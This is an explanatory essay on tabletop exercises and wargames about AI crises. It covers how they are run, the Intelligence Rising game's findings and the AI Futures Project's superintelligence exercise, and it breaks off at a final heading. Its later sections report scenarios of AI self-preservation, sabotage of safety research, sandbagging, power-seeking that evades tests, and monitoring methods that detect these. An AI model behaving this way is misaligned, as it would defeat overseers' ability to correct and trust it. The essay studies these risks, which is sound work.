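# Tabletop exercises and wargames for AI crises in companies and governments

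## What a crisis exercise is and how one is run

A crisis exercise is a structured rehearsal of decisions in an invented emergency. Companies, governments and researchers now run such exercises about artificial intelligence. In a typical one, a company that builds the most capable AI models tests a new model and finds it far more capable than anyone there expected. The company's leaders, and any officials they choose to call, have days to decide whether to stop work on the model, release it, restrict it to a few users or report it to the government.

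Every option has a drawback. A company that stops may lose its lead to a rival that carries on, and a company that releases the model also gives it to people who will misuse it. If only staff can use it, they rely on a system they have barely tested. Reporting helps only if an official knows what to do with the report. The leaders also can't work out the best course alone, since it depends on what the rival and the government do next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier work to list the conditions that make acting out a problem worthwhile, and a sudden jump in AI capability meets all of them: the outcome depends on how several parties' choices interact, nobody has a clear list of the options, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision-makers' interests conflict.

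The method began in the military. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) dates modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised a game of battlefield manoeuvre that the chief of the general staff introduced to the army. RAND, the American policy research institute, used games to study Cold War strategy, and RAND Europe links the idea of a Washington–Moscow hotline to a 1961 game. Emergency planners rehearse disasters in much the same way, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a common doctrine for such exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020).

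### Tabletop exercises, wargames and role-play

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario and decide what they would do, without moving real people or equipment. A facilitator runs the exercise and presents the scenario. In the simplest version in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the facilitator describes an emergency up to the present moment, and the group works through a list of problems while the scenario stays the same.

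A wargame has opposing sides, and each side's choices change what the others face next. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes the game designer Peter Perla's definition, which centers on how events in the game affect the players' decisions and how those decisions affect events. The subject need not be a war. The definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* covers any conflict or competition in which people make decisions and then have to respond to the consequences.

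People use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely, and the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the field has no single accepted definition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) classes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams race to build advanced AI, as a tabletop exercise, although the teams compete. Sebastian Bae, in RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), lists a FEMA tabletop exercise for businesses as an example of an educational wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation reserves the word "exercise" for events that check whether people follow their training and plans. It is therefore safer to ignore the label and ask whether the players' choices changed what happened next.

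Either format can include role-play, in which players take on parts and act as the people in those positions would. In emergency planning, people mostly play themselves, and HSEEP defines a player as someone who discusses or performs their regular role. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, people from a range of backgrounds played presidents, defence ministers and chief executives. A researcher playing the US president has to guess at the habits of the job, which a fire chief playing a fire chief already has.

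### One turn, from briefing to debrief

The invented turn below follows the order of play that Avin and colleagues describe. Players negotiate and choose private and public actions, and then the facilitator tells them how the world has changed.

Ten people sit at three tables, playing the company with the new model, a rival company and the government. The facilitator opens by briefing them on the scenario. It is Monday. The company's model can do in a day programming that takes the company's engineers two weeks, and it has found ways to break into software that banks use. The safety team wants three more weeks of tests. The rival plans to launch its own model in ten days. Each table also gets a private sheet, and the rival's players learn from theirs that their model is weaker than their publicity suggests. The turn covers three days in the scenario, and the players have forty minutes to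 play it.

Fifteen minutes in, the facilitator hands the company's table a card with news that a reporter has part of the test results and will publish on Wednesday. The card is an inject, a new piece of scenario information that players receive during play. The company's players had leaned towards saying nothing until the tests were over, and the facilitator timed the card to force the choice they were putting off. The player in the chief executive's role now walks over to the government table and offers to describe the model's hacking ability if the officials keep it quiet. The officials want the full results. The company's lawyer asks which law obliges the company to hand them over, and nobody at either table knows.

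The players at each table then write down their actions. The company publicly announces a delay but privately lets forty engineers keep using the model, and it tells the officials about the hacking but not the programming. The rival secretly brings its launch forward to Friday. The government asks an intelligence agency for an assessment and makes no statement.

Someone now has to decide what happens as a result of these moves, a step called adjudication. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes four ways to do it: an expert rules on the outcome, the players agree on one, a model or simulation produces it, or fixed rules determine it. In the invented turn, the facilitator thinks the officials have about a one-in-three chance of hearing about the forty engineers, announces that a one or a two on a die means they do, and rolls a two. The next turn therefore starts on Thursday morning with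 the story out, the officials aware that the company held something back, and the rival due to launch the next day. A basic tabletop exercise would have no table playing the rival and no die, and the facilitator would move on to the second problem on the list whatever the company had chosen.

The one-in-three chance was the facilitator's own estimate. A designer of naval games can build a table of outcomes from past battles, but nobody has a comparable record of AI capability jumps, so the facilitator's beliefs about AI influence the results. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in their early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that an adjudicator can turn into a "dominant player". Dice don't remove the problem, because someone still has to set the odds. It helps more to write down the reasoning behind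 each ruling and let the players dispute it afterwards.

They get that chance in the debrief. The facilitator reveals what the players at each table hid from the others, and the players argue about the rulings and review how the exercise went. American planners call the session straight after play a hot wash, and CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency, sets three questions for it: whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, and what gaps need attention. In the invented case, the biggest gap is that the company had no rule for when to call the government and no named contact there.

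The after-action report describes what players did and what should change. Under the HSEEP doctrine, each corrective action needs an owner and a deadline, and the organisation tracks it until it is complete. "Improve communication with the government" has no owner or deadline, so a better version would be "The general counsel agrees a reporting threshold and a named contact with the ministry by 1 March." The company might then add the threshold to its playbook, a response plan written before a crisis.

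### Four purposes, and why success at one doesn't carry over

People run these exercises to explore an unfamiliar problem, train the players, test a written plan, or persuade an audience. The handbooks recognise the first three purposes in some form. NATO Allied Command Transformation and Bae both divide wargames into those that produce knowledge for analysts and those that teach the players. Bae's example of the first kind is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a bioterrorist attack. The UK Ministry of Defence has three categories: education and training, planning, and executive decisions.

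Persuasion is a fairly common purpose of games, though it is rarely listed separately. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advertises games as a way to communicate lessons to stakeholders. The Hoover Institution, at Stanford University, describes games as tools of influence and notes that organisations have changed the rules or leaked the results to help their own cause.

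Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, sorted policy games differently in a 2020 study that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* summarises:

- A system exploration game draws out experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it may develop.
- An alternative conditions game compares how people decide when the circumstances differ, for instance with and without a legal duty to report a dangerous model.
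- An innovation game looks for options that break with the usual ones.
- An evaluation game judges what players do against a set standard.

All four types serve to inform policy, so they divide up exploring and testing more finely and leave training and persuasion aside.

The purposes matter because each has its own measure of success. If the players in the invented turn hit on a legal question that nobody had considered, the turn would have succeeded as exploration, but the organisers still wouldn't know whether those players would handle the same situation better next time. To find out, they would have to watch the players decide again and compare the two attempts. Exploring and training can also require different designs. A familiar game may be good practice, but an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that organisations that keep reusing old designs can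 expect fewer new insights from them. Similarly, Francis McHugh wrote in a 1966 US Naval War College text, quoted by the UK Ministry of Defence, that a game may give commanders experience or information, and that in practice it is better to aim at one.

An exercise that tests a plan needs stricter rules than an exploratory one. Players have to follow the plan for the exercise to test it, while an exploratory exercise benefits when they feel free to drop it. The handbooks differ on how much such a test can establish. The HSEEP doctrine includes validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop exercise, while NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that wargames are not validation tools by themselves. For AI, the NATO position seems closer to right. A discussion can reveal a gap in a shutdown plan, such as a step that depends on a manager who left last year, but it can't show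 that the plan works because the players don't carry out the shutdown.

Persuasion is the easiest purpose to mistake for the others. A minister may leave an exercise shaken and set up a new office within the month. The exercise has then persuaded its audience, but a very unlikely scenario might have persuaded them just as well. According to Bae and both military handbooks, a wargame can explore what might happen but cannot predict what will.

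### From an exercise to a better decision

The usual hope behind a rehearsal is that some later, real decision will go better because of it. For that to happen, a chain of six things has to hold:

1. The players or observers find a real weakness.
2. Someone records it.
3. Someone fixes it.
4. The fix lasts until the crisis.
5. The right people, those who know about the fix or who learned from the exercise, are still in post.
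6. The real crisis resembles the rehearsed one closely enough for the lesson to apply.

The company's lack of a government contact could go unnoticed or unfixed at any stage. If the facilitator's scenario had put an official in the boardroom from the start, nobody would have noticed that the company didn't know whom to call. The report's writer might leave the gap out because it embarrasses the sponsor, or the general counsel might miss the deadline for fixing it with nobody checking. Even if the company fixes the gap, the ministry may reorganise two years later and the phone number may stop working, or the general counsel may move to a rival and the successor may never open the playbook. The real crisis may also come from a model that is already on sale, which a reporting threshold written for unreleased models won't cover.

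The chain can fail often even if each link usually holds. As an illustration, if each of the six links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Real links probably aren't independent, since an organisation that is careless about recording problems is likely to be careless about fixing them too, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

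The benefits of an exercise depend to different degrees on keeping the same staff and on the real crisis resembling the rehearsed one. A fix to equipment or law can survive a complete change of staff, but the benefit of training is lost when the players leave. Planners can also depend less on a close match between the rehearsed crisis and the real one by looking for no-regret actions, which are worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proves true. For example, a company will want a working line to the right official whether its model has been stolen, is malfunctioning or is simply better than expected.

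Evidence is much easier to get for some of the links between an exercise and a better crisis response than for others. After-action reports record the weaknesses found in an exercise, and an organisation that tracks its corrective actions can show that it fixed them. Only in a real emergency can it learn whether the fixes lasted, whether the right people were there to use them and whether the crisis was similar enough to the exercise. Even then, a study of effectiveness has to estimate what the same leaders would have done without the exercise.

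## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race to advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game, and groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities have played it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2025 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri in the journal *Futures*, draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. It reports that no team held back its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This finding is hard to interpret without knowing the rules, which gave teams strong reasons to go ahead.

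### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

The idea for the game came from Avin's 2017 visit to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Avin and two others there role-played a future of AI that ended badly. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) also credits a review of methods for studying the future, which identified role-play as an important tool.

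By early 2020 Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher had tested the game at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. For most of that time it had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, such as a president, a weapons maker or a UN official, and could try anything they liked. Avin and colleagues wanted realistic but not overly cautious play, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and press reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The sources for those reports were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe.

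The stories varied so much that the designers struggled to find patterns across games. In September 2019 they held a five-day workshop in Oxford and wrote a structured version with fixed teams, limited resources and a set path of AI research. It had eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company). A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the designers then built an online version, which they began testing that April. They simplified the research path and added explicit conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players using the same online materials on laptops and phones.

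The designers deliberately restricted the game to two governments and two companies. When the game was still free-form, they had tried other teams and found that those unable to build or regulate advanced AI had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. This restriction means the game handles newcomers poorly. The facilitators concede that start-ups led much of the real progress in AI, while in their games start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks. They had included Microsoft mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, assuming the partnership would last.

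### The rules

Each team is trying, among other things, to build radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced level of AI in the game, which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or industry did. To reach it, a team works through a technology tree, a chart of which technologies it needs before it can pursue others. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has several levels, and at level four, basic research unlocks two systems that count as RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent with goals of its own. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large set of specialised AI systems that together can do almost any task without a single agent in charge.

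Teams gain benefits as they advance. In the introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the first level of the language lane unlocks a text-completion product worth one point of budget and an automated propaganda capability worth one point of soft power. Soft power is a team's influence over opinion, talent and law. Each team also has scores for hard power, which is military force, and cyber power, which it uses to hack others and defend itself.

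A round represents two years and takes about half an hour to play, and a game has four to six rounds. The teams first negotiate, and can promise each other whatever they like. Each team then does two things:

- It chooses two policy actions, which the players write in their own words. At least one has to be public, and the other can be secret.
- It assigns all its AI talent to research or products. In the later version "talent" stands for researchers, data and computing power together, and a team can keep this work secret too.

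The limit of two actions forces players to leave most problems alone. Every team commits to its actions before it knows what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once using six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. The facilitator announces public results to the room and gives secret results only to the teams involved.

A team wins if it safely develops RTAI, or if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest team's for a full round. Everyone loses if someone develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures, or if a shared score for global stability reaches zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10. It falls when teams attack each other and when nobody deals with the "concerns" that new AI products create, such as mass unemployment. Every second round includes a US election, which the facilitator decides by rolling a die after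 weighing the state of the economy, unrest and foreign interference.

### One round with the dice

In an invented third round, global stability is at 6. China's team has four points of cyber power, and no other team has more than two.

| Team | Public action | Second action | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Announces a safety partnership with the US government | Secretly hires researchers away from Tencent | Four units on the next language technology, one on safety |
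| US government | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Passes a law against AI disinformation, also public | One unit on finding software flaws |
| China | Proposes a treaty on AI safety | Secretly hacks Alphabet with three points of cyber power | One unit on safety |
| Tencent | Funds university scholarships | Publicly lobbies for cheaper electricity | Three units on a new product |

The 2020 version gave a research project one die for each unit of talent. If hacking works the same way and a single 5 or 6 is enough, the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)^*n*, or 33% for one die, 70% for three and 80% for four.

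Alphabet's four research dice show 2, 3, 5 and 1, so the company gets its new language technology. Its one safety die shows a 4, so the safety project fails. China rolls a 6, a 1 and a 4 and copies Alphabet's research. The facilitator tells China's players in private, and they pass the news to Tencent. Alphabet's players hear nothing and believe they are a round ahead. In public, the new technology puts office workers out of work, no team has an action left to deal with it, and stability falls to 5.

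Alphabet could not respond to the hack because every team had committed to its action before the dice were rolled. China could instead have spent the action on raising its cyber power from four to five. That would have put it three points ahead of every other team, and holding that lead for a full round would have won it the game without RTAI. A player who reads the victory conditions closely will therefore build up cyber power and watch any other team that does the same.

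### Who played, and how the facilitators gathered their findings

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI risk. The other 38 games were for existing groups: seven think tanks or non-profits, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurers and three others. These 38 games usually had 8 to 12 players each. In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, over half were training to do so.

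The players knew far more about AI than the public does, but they were rarely the people whose parts they played. The study also doesn't report the four AI company games separately, so readers can't tell whether people who work at AI companies played those companies any differently from students.

The evidence is what three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, remembered of the games. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, recounting its story and ranking the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours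 kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Finally, the three met and sorted their answers into groups.

This was a sensible way to collect recollections, and it kept the facilitators from influencing each other as they wrote. But it can't recover details that nobody wrote down. Most of the games had no form, and the earliest were nearly four years in the past by the end. As a result, the findings are mostly given as "often" or "in most games", with few counts. Facilitators are also more likely to remember a dramatic ending, such as a nuclear exchange, than an afternoon in which little happened.

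Another problem, which the facilitators acknowledge, is that they designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the study. They also shared lessons with one another throughout, so three matching recollections are weaker evidence than three independent ones. Because players write their actions in their own words, the facilitators had to judge on the spot what most of those actions led to.

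### Theft, broken agreements, slow governments and attacks

The facilitators describe the theft of AI secrets as one of the most common events across all the games. Sometimes the thieves took model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and sometimes the methods behind them. Late in a game, one alliance surprisingly often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, and a single successful hack could wipe out the research lead in the last round. Even when companies and governments pooled their cyber power for defence, they sometimes lost because of unlucky dice rolls.

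Frequent hacking is roughly what one would expect from a game that gives every team a cyber score, allows secret actions and counts a big enough cyber lead as a victory. How often the attacks surprised their victims depended more on the players. Teams would spend several rounds on research and discover near the end that they had never secured it. Players also seemed to regard a cyberattack as a smaller breach of norms than a military attack. The facilitators thought a cyber build-up could be more destabilising than a military one, possibly because teams could hide it, while they usually built up their armies openly.

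When players portrayed the US and Chinese leaderships realistically, the race often ended in hurried last-round negotiations, which usually produced nothing that both governments could accept. Only a few games saw an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. In those, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying or defecting, and usually at least one defected. Asking may give players the idea of defecting, although a real treaty would create the same temptation. The facilitators told players how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort had gone into verification, so the rule does reward a well-designed treaty. Avin and colleagues had noticed in the early games that cooperation came more easily when it began early, or when players saw a common threat such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

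Government teams were slow, and some players were still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons even when companies were automating large numbers of jobs or closing in on RTAI. Some governments took strong action on AI safety early and then lost interest. Stability often fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. The designers acknowledge that they built in much of this result. They set the game up so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted first, so the games can't be used as evidence that governments are slower than companies. But government players, many of whom knew the subject well, did have trouble thinking of useful policies with half an hour per round and two actions to use. The facilitators take this as a reason for governments to bring in outside experts early, which seems fair.

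The facilitators worried most about attacks by the side that was behind. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from completing RTAI, usually with China and Tencent on one side and the United States and an American company on the other. These attacks could be cyber or military operations, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave the survivors a reason to rush AI development.

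Such an attack makes sense within the rules. When a rival is one successful roll from victory, attacking might save a team that would otherwise probably lose. Real leaders could reason in the same way if they believed that RTAI would give its owner lasting dominance, and several of the facilitators' recommendations assume that they would. The facilitators came to favour treaties guaranteeing the independence of countries without RTAI, which would give those countries less reason to attack. That proposal deserves attention even if the game is unrealistic, but the games are weak evidence that an attack is likely, because the rules have winners and a known end.

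The findings about particular countries are even weaker. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the facilitators say that over the years they grew more accepting of the idea of China "winning" the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. But the players came mostly from Europe and the United States. Of the 35 games held in person, 21 were in the United Kingdom and none was in China, and the facilitators report that many players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, so the games largely show how Europeans and Americans imagine a careful Chinese government. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements and ended badly, but this finding is doubtful too, because the facilitators found that even American players had difficulty switching from one party's president to the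 other's.

### The final safety roll

When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator uses a dice roll to determine whether the system is safe. Safety research from earlier rounds should help, though facilitators differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system. Several teams often reached RTAI in the same final round because they had stolen each other's work or a breakthrough had become public. Each team then rolled separately, and if any system was unsafe, the ending was bad for everyone.

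This rule has a large effect. If each of three teams has an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The table shows this chance for other numbers of teams and other odds.

| Chance that each system is safe | One team | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
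| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

For three teams to have an 80% chance that all their systems are safe, each system would need to be about 93% likely to be safe. Under this rule, a last round with several RTAI systems can easily end badly even when every team has been fairly careful.

The rule rests on two assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. The first is that the systems fail independently. If all three companies used the same safety methods, their systems would be more likely to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all three were safe would be between 51% and 80%. The second is that one unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome. People who expect safe AI systems to help contain an unsafe one would want a less strict rule, while those who think a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage would keep it.

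The facilitators write that humanity's survival came down to a roll of the dice in nearly all the races they describe, and that this should be unacceptable to everyone. That is a reasonable view of the real risk, but the games were almost certain to produce this result, since even those with a working treaty typically ended with a roll.

### Why no team waited

No team in the observed games delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all the games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that option. Many players knew about AI safety, and some had argued for it in character throughout the game. The facilitators call the company teams' conduct hypocritical because they worked hard to persuade governments that safety was important and then cut corners at the end.

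The finding is fairly solid as a description of how people play this game. A facilitator would remember a team that delayed, because the delay would have changed the ending. If the choice came up in 40 independent games and players delayed 7% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one delay would be about 95%. The games weren't fully independent, and "almost all" isn't an exact count, but delay must have been rare, if it happened at all.

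The games are a much less clear guide to how people would behave outside them, because the rules make waiting unattractive. If three teams each have an 80% safe system in the last round and all three deploy, there is a 51% chance that all the systems are safe and all three teams win. If one team waits while the other two deploy, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 64%, but the team that waited wins nothing. So a player who wants to win will deploy, while one who cares only about the fate of the imaginary world will wait, unless waiting leads to something worse, such as a rival's attack.

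The game's time limit also affects players' decisions. A real company can use a three-month delay to test its system, but a team that delays in the final round has no later round for testing. After four hours of play, players also want to see how the story ends, and some may have deployed their systems out of curiosity. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all of the early games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI as hard as they could, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble.

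In the same study, the facilitators list pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS among the actions that frequently led to better outcomes. Players sometimes paused at that stage, but they never chose to wait in the last round, once the system existed. A team that pauses in round three doesn't yet have RTAI. It gives up some speed, but gains rounds in which to finish the missing safety research and improve the odds of the final roll. By the last round, a rival may be about to deploy, and the only benefit of waiting is a lower chance of disaster.

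The evidence that early pauses lead to better endings is limited. The study doesn't report how many games had one or how those games compared with the rest, and the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Players who agree to pause are probably also more willing to share safety research and less inclined to attack one another, so the pause may be only partly responsible for the better ending.

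To find out how much of the no-delay result comes from the rules, the organisers could run some games with two guaranteed extra rounds after the first RTAI system is ready, and others with no individual winners, and see whether anyone waits. In Elizabeth Bartels's terms, this would be an alternative conditions game. None of the 43 games had that purpose, and the study describes Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching tool.

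Until someone runs that comparison, the finding shows only that, in this setting, a safety plan failed every time it depended on the leading company choosing to stop at the last moment with rivals close behind. Rules agreed earlier, while stopping still meant giving up little, held at least sometimes.

### What players took away

If Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, its effect on the players matters more than who won. The facilitators believe this effect can be large. They say players came to see a radical transformation by AI as possible and became comfortable discussing it at work, where it might otherwise have seemed too speculative. Players also seemed to become humbler about planning, after watching other teams pursue goals that wrecked their own, and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. Within a single game, players tended to worry about privacy,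 disinformation and biased algorithms in the first two rounds, and were usually talking about catastrophe by the end.

The facilitators acknowledge that they formed these impressions while talking to players during the games and immediately afterward. Players whose game has just ended in disaster because of a bad roll will probably talk about catastrophe for a while. Those conversations can't show whether the players think differently a month later or do anything differently at work.

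The team has collected better evidence. CSER says it surveys players before and after a game, observes them during play and has the facilitator assess the session, and it promised academic papers "shortly". Avin also described further papers as forthcoming, and the 2025 study says a separate evaluation using surveys and interviews will be published in due course. Lara Mani, who helped develop the online version, and colleagues were to report this evaluation, but it does not appear to have been published as of December 2026. The published evidence on players therefore consists of the facilitators' impressions and a remark in the 2020 paper that most players of the free-form games were interested in playing again.

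Even a good before-and-after survey would be hard to interpret, because the game pushes players' beliefs in one direction. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. In the early games, they told players this at every debrief. If a survey found that players expected faster progress after the game, it would confirm that the design works, but not that the players' new beliefs are more accurate.

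The facilitators write that, to their chagrin, the game's sped-up timeline proved surprisingly accurate, and that the technology tree they drew in 2020 was a reasonable approximation of AI progress up to 2024. Players who left with shorter timelines were therefore probably better informed about the pace of AI than when they arrived. No one has similarly checked what they learned about treaties, attacks or the behaviour of companies.

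### The Policy Tree and later games

In 2023 the designers added a Policy Tree, which builds recent research on governing advanced AI into the game. The study excludes every game that used it. This makes the 43 games easier to compare, but the findings on slow and unimaginative governments come only from players who lacked this help. If government teams do much better with the Policy Tree, part of the problem in the earlier games was that players couldn't think of good policies in half an hour, which a real ministry with a prepared list might not struggle to do. If they do no better, the cause is more likely to be the pace of the technology or the players' priorities. The team has not yet published results from the games that used the Policy Tree.

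The game has continued after the study period. In 2024 its contributors transferred the rights to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity set up in 2022 to manage it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported in March 2025 that a typical game still had four teams, but the companies could now be OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. A larger group could add Google. The game took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed, and that online players tended to lose interest or start answering email.

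Gruetzemacher also hoped to run the game for officials in Washington, particularly members of the Trump administration, to help them see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. His aim was to persuade as much as to explore, though serving officials would also know more than most players in the 43 games did about what a president can order and what Congress will block.

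## The AI Futures Project's superintelligence exercise

Intelligence Rising ends around the time someone builds AI that could transform society, and a dice roll decides whether that AI is safe. The AI Futures Project's exercise covers the months around that moment in more detail, and one player acts as the AI. The project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to do forecasting at OpenAI.

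In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, by the end of 2027, become superintelligent, which the project defines as better than people at every task. The scenario has two endings, a disastrous one in which the leading company keeps racing and a more hopeful one in which it slows down. The exercise lets players look for other endings. The project calls it a tabletop exercise, though in practice it is a wargame.

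### How many games informed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reports in its introduction that about 25 exercises informed its scenario. The project's *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people as having informed the scenario, and gives a total of over 30 that the team has run. These figures are compatible, since the total may include games that came too late to affect the text. About 25 seems the best estimate of the number that informed the scenario. At 8 to 14 players each, 25 games would have 200 to 350 places, which fits "hundreds of different people", while 13 games would have at most 182.

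*AI 2027* also shapes the exercise. Players now start from a point inside its scenario, and AI improves at the scenario's pace. A game that ends much as the scenario does is therefore only weak support for the forecast.

### The opening position and the clock

The exercise opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides. The organisers chose this date because it is the last point in their scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no company's security is likely to be good enough to stop China from stealing its weights in the near future.

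Those are defensible guesses, but they limit what the exercise can explore. Players can't find out whether better security would have prevented the theft, or whether an agreement made two years earlier would have held. Intelligence Rising's facilitators thought early pauses often helped, but this exercise starts after most of the opportunities for one have gone.

The exercise takes four hours, according to the organisers, though one player remembered it taking more than six. Each 30-minute round represents a few months. The roles include the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies and Europe, and a single player may play everyone who works on AI safety.

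The exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence. If a round covers three months, the players have three rounds, or an hour and a half of talking, to notice the danger, negotiate a treaty and start enforcing it. How much this matters depends on whether the real pace would be similar. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its scenario. At a fifth of the speed, nine months would become nearly four years, and a government that looks hopelessly slow in the exercise might manage quite well.

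In April 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that real events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate the opening position would arrive around spring 2028, and the nine months would become about fourteen, leaving a little more time to react. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. So the organisers still expect something like their opening position.

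### Steven Adler plays the AI

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one game and described it in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025. A dozen people took part, including players representing the US president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the game. Each player was supposed to pursue their character's goals, using what they knew about AI or national security.

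Adler first had to roll dice to determine the AI's values. The organisers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful AI might share human values or might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't want. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put preserving itself ahead of doing right by humanity when the two conflicted. It then grew more capable every round, including at training AIs more powerful than itself.

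This role is subtler than that of an AI that hates people. Until its survival is at stake, an AI with these values has little reason to behave differently from a safe one, so the human players may see nothing wrong for several rounds. Their best chance of catching it is probably early, while it is still roughly as smart as the person playing it and before it has trained a successor that shares its goals.

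*AI 2027* describes in some detail how a company might catch such a system. In the scenario, an older AI model that tests the company's best one finds that copies of it do better at some safety research when random noise is added, as though the newer model had been using effort to sabotage the work. Tools that read the newer model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover more than its tasks call for. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but all the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. After noticing the problem, someone therefore still has to act on an ambiguous warning when doing so could lose the company its lead.

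Players have misjudged AIs in both directions. In one game, the safety tests missed an AI that wanted power but kept to some ethical limits, because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. In another, according to a second-hand account, the American side's AI was safe but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, it said it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and they concluded to their horror that it was misaligned. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to make the transition smooth. In a third game, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. Free-form games can turn up scenarios like this one, which few people would put in a forecast.

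Adler called the article "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk", which is some evidence that the exercise can teach an expert something. But Adler already agreed with the organisers that nobody can reliably give an AI the right values, and had published an article about the danger of AI with a survival instinct less than two weeks earlier. It would be more informative to know how the exercise affects someone who arrives thinking the whole story is far-fetched.

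### A worried Washington and a worried Beijing

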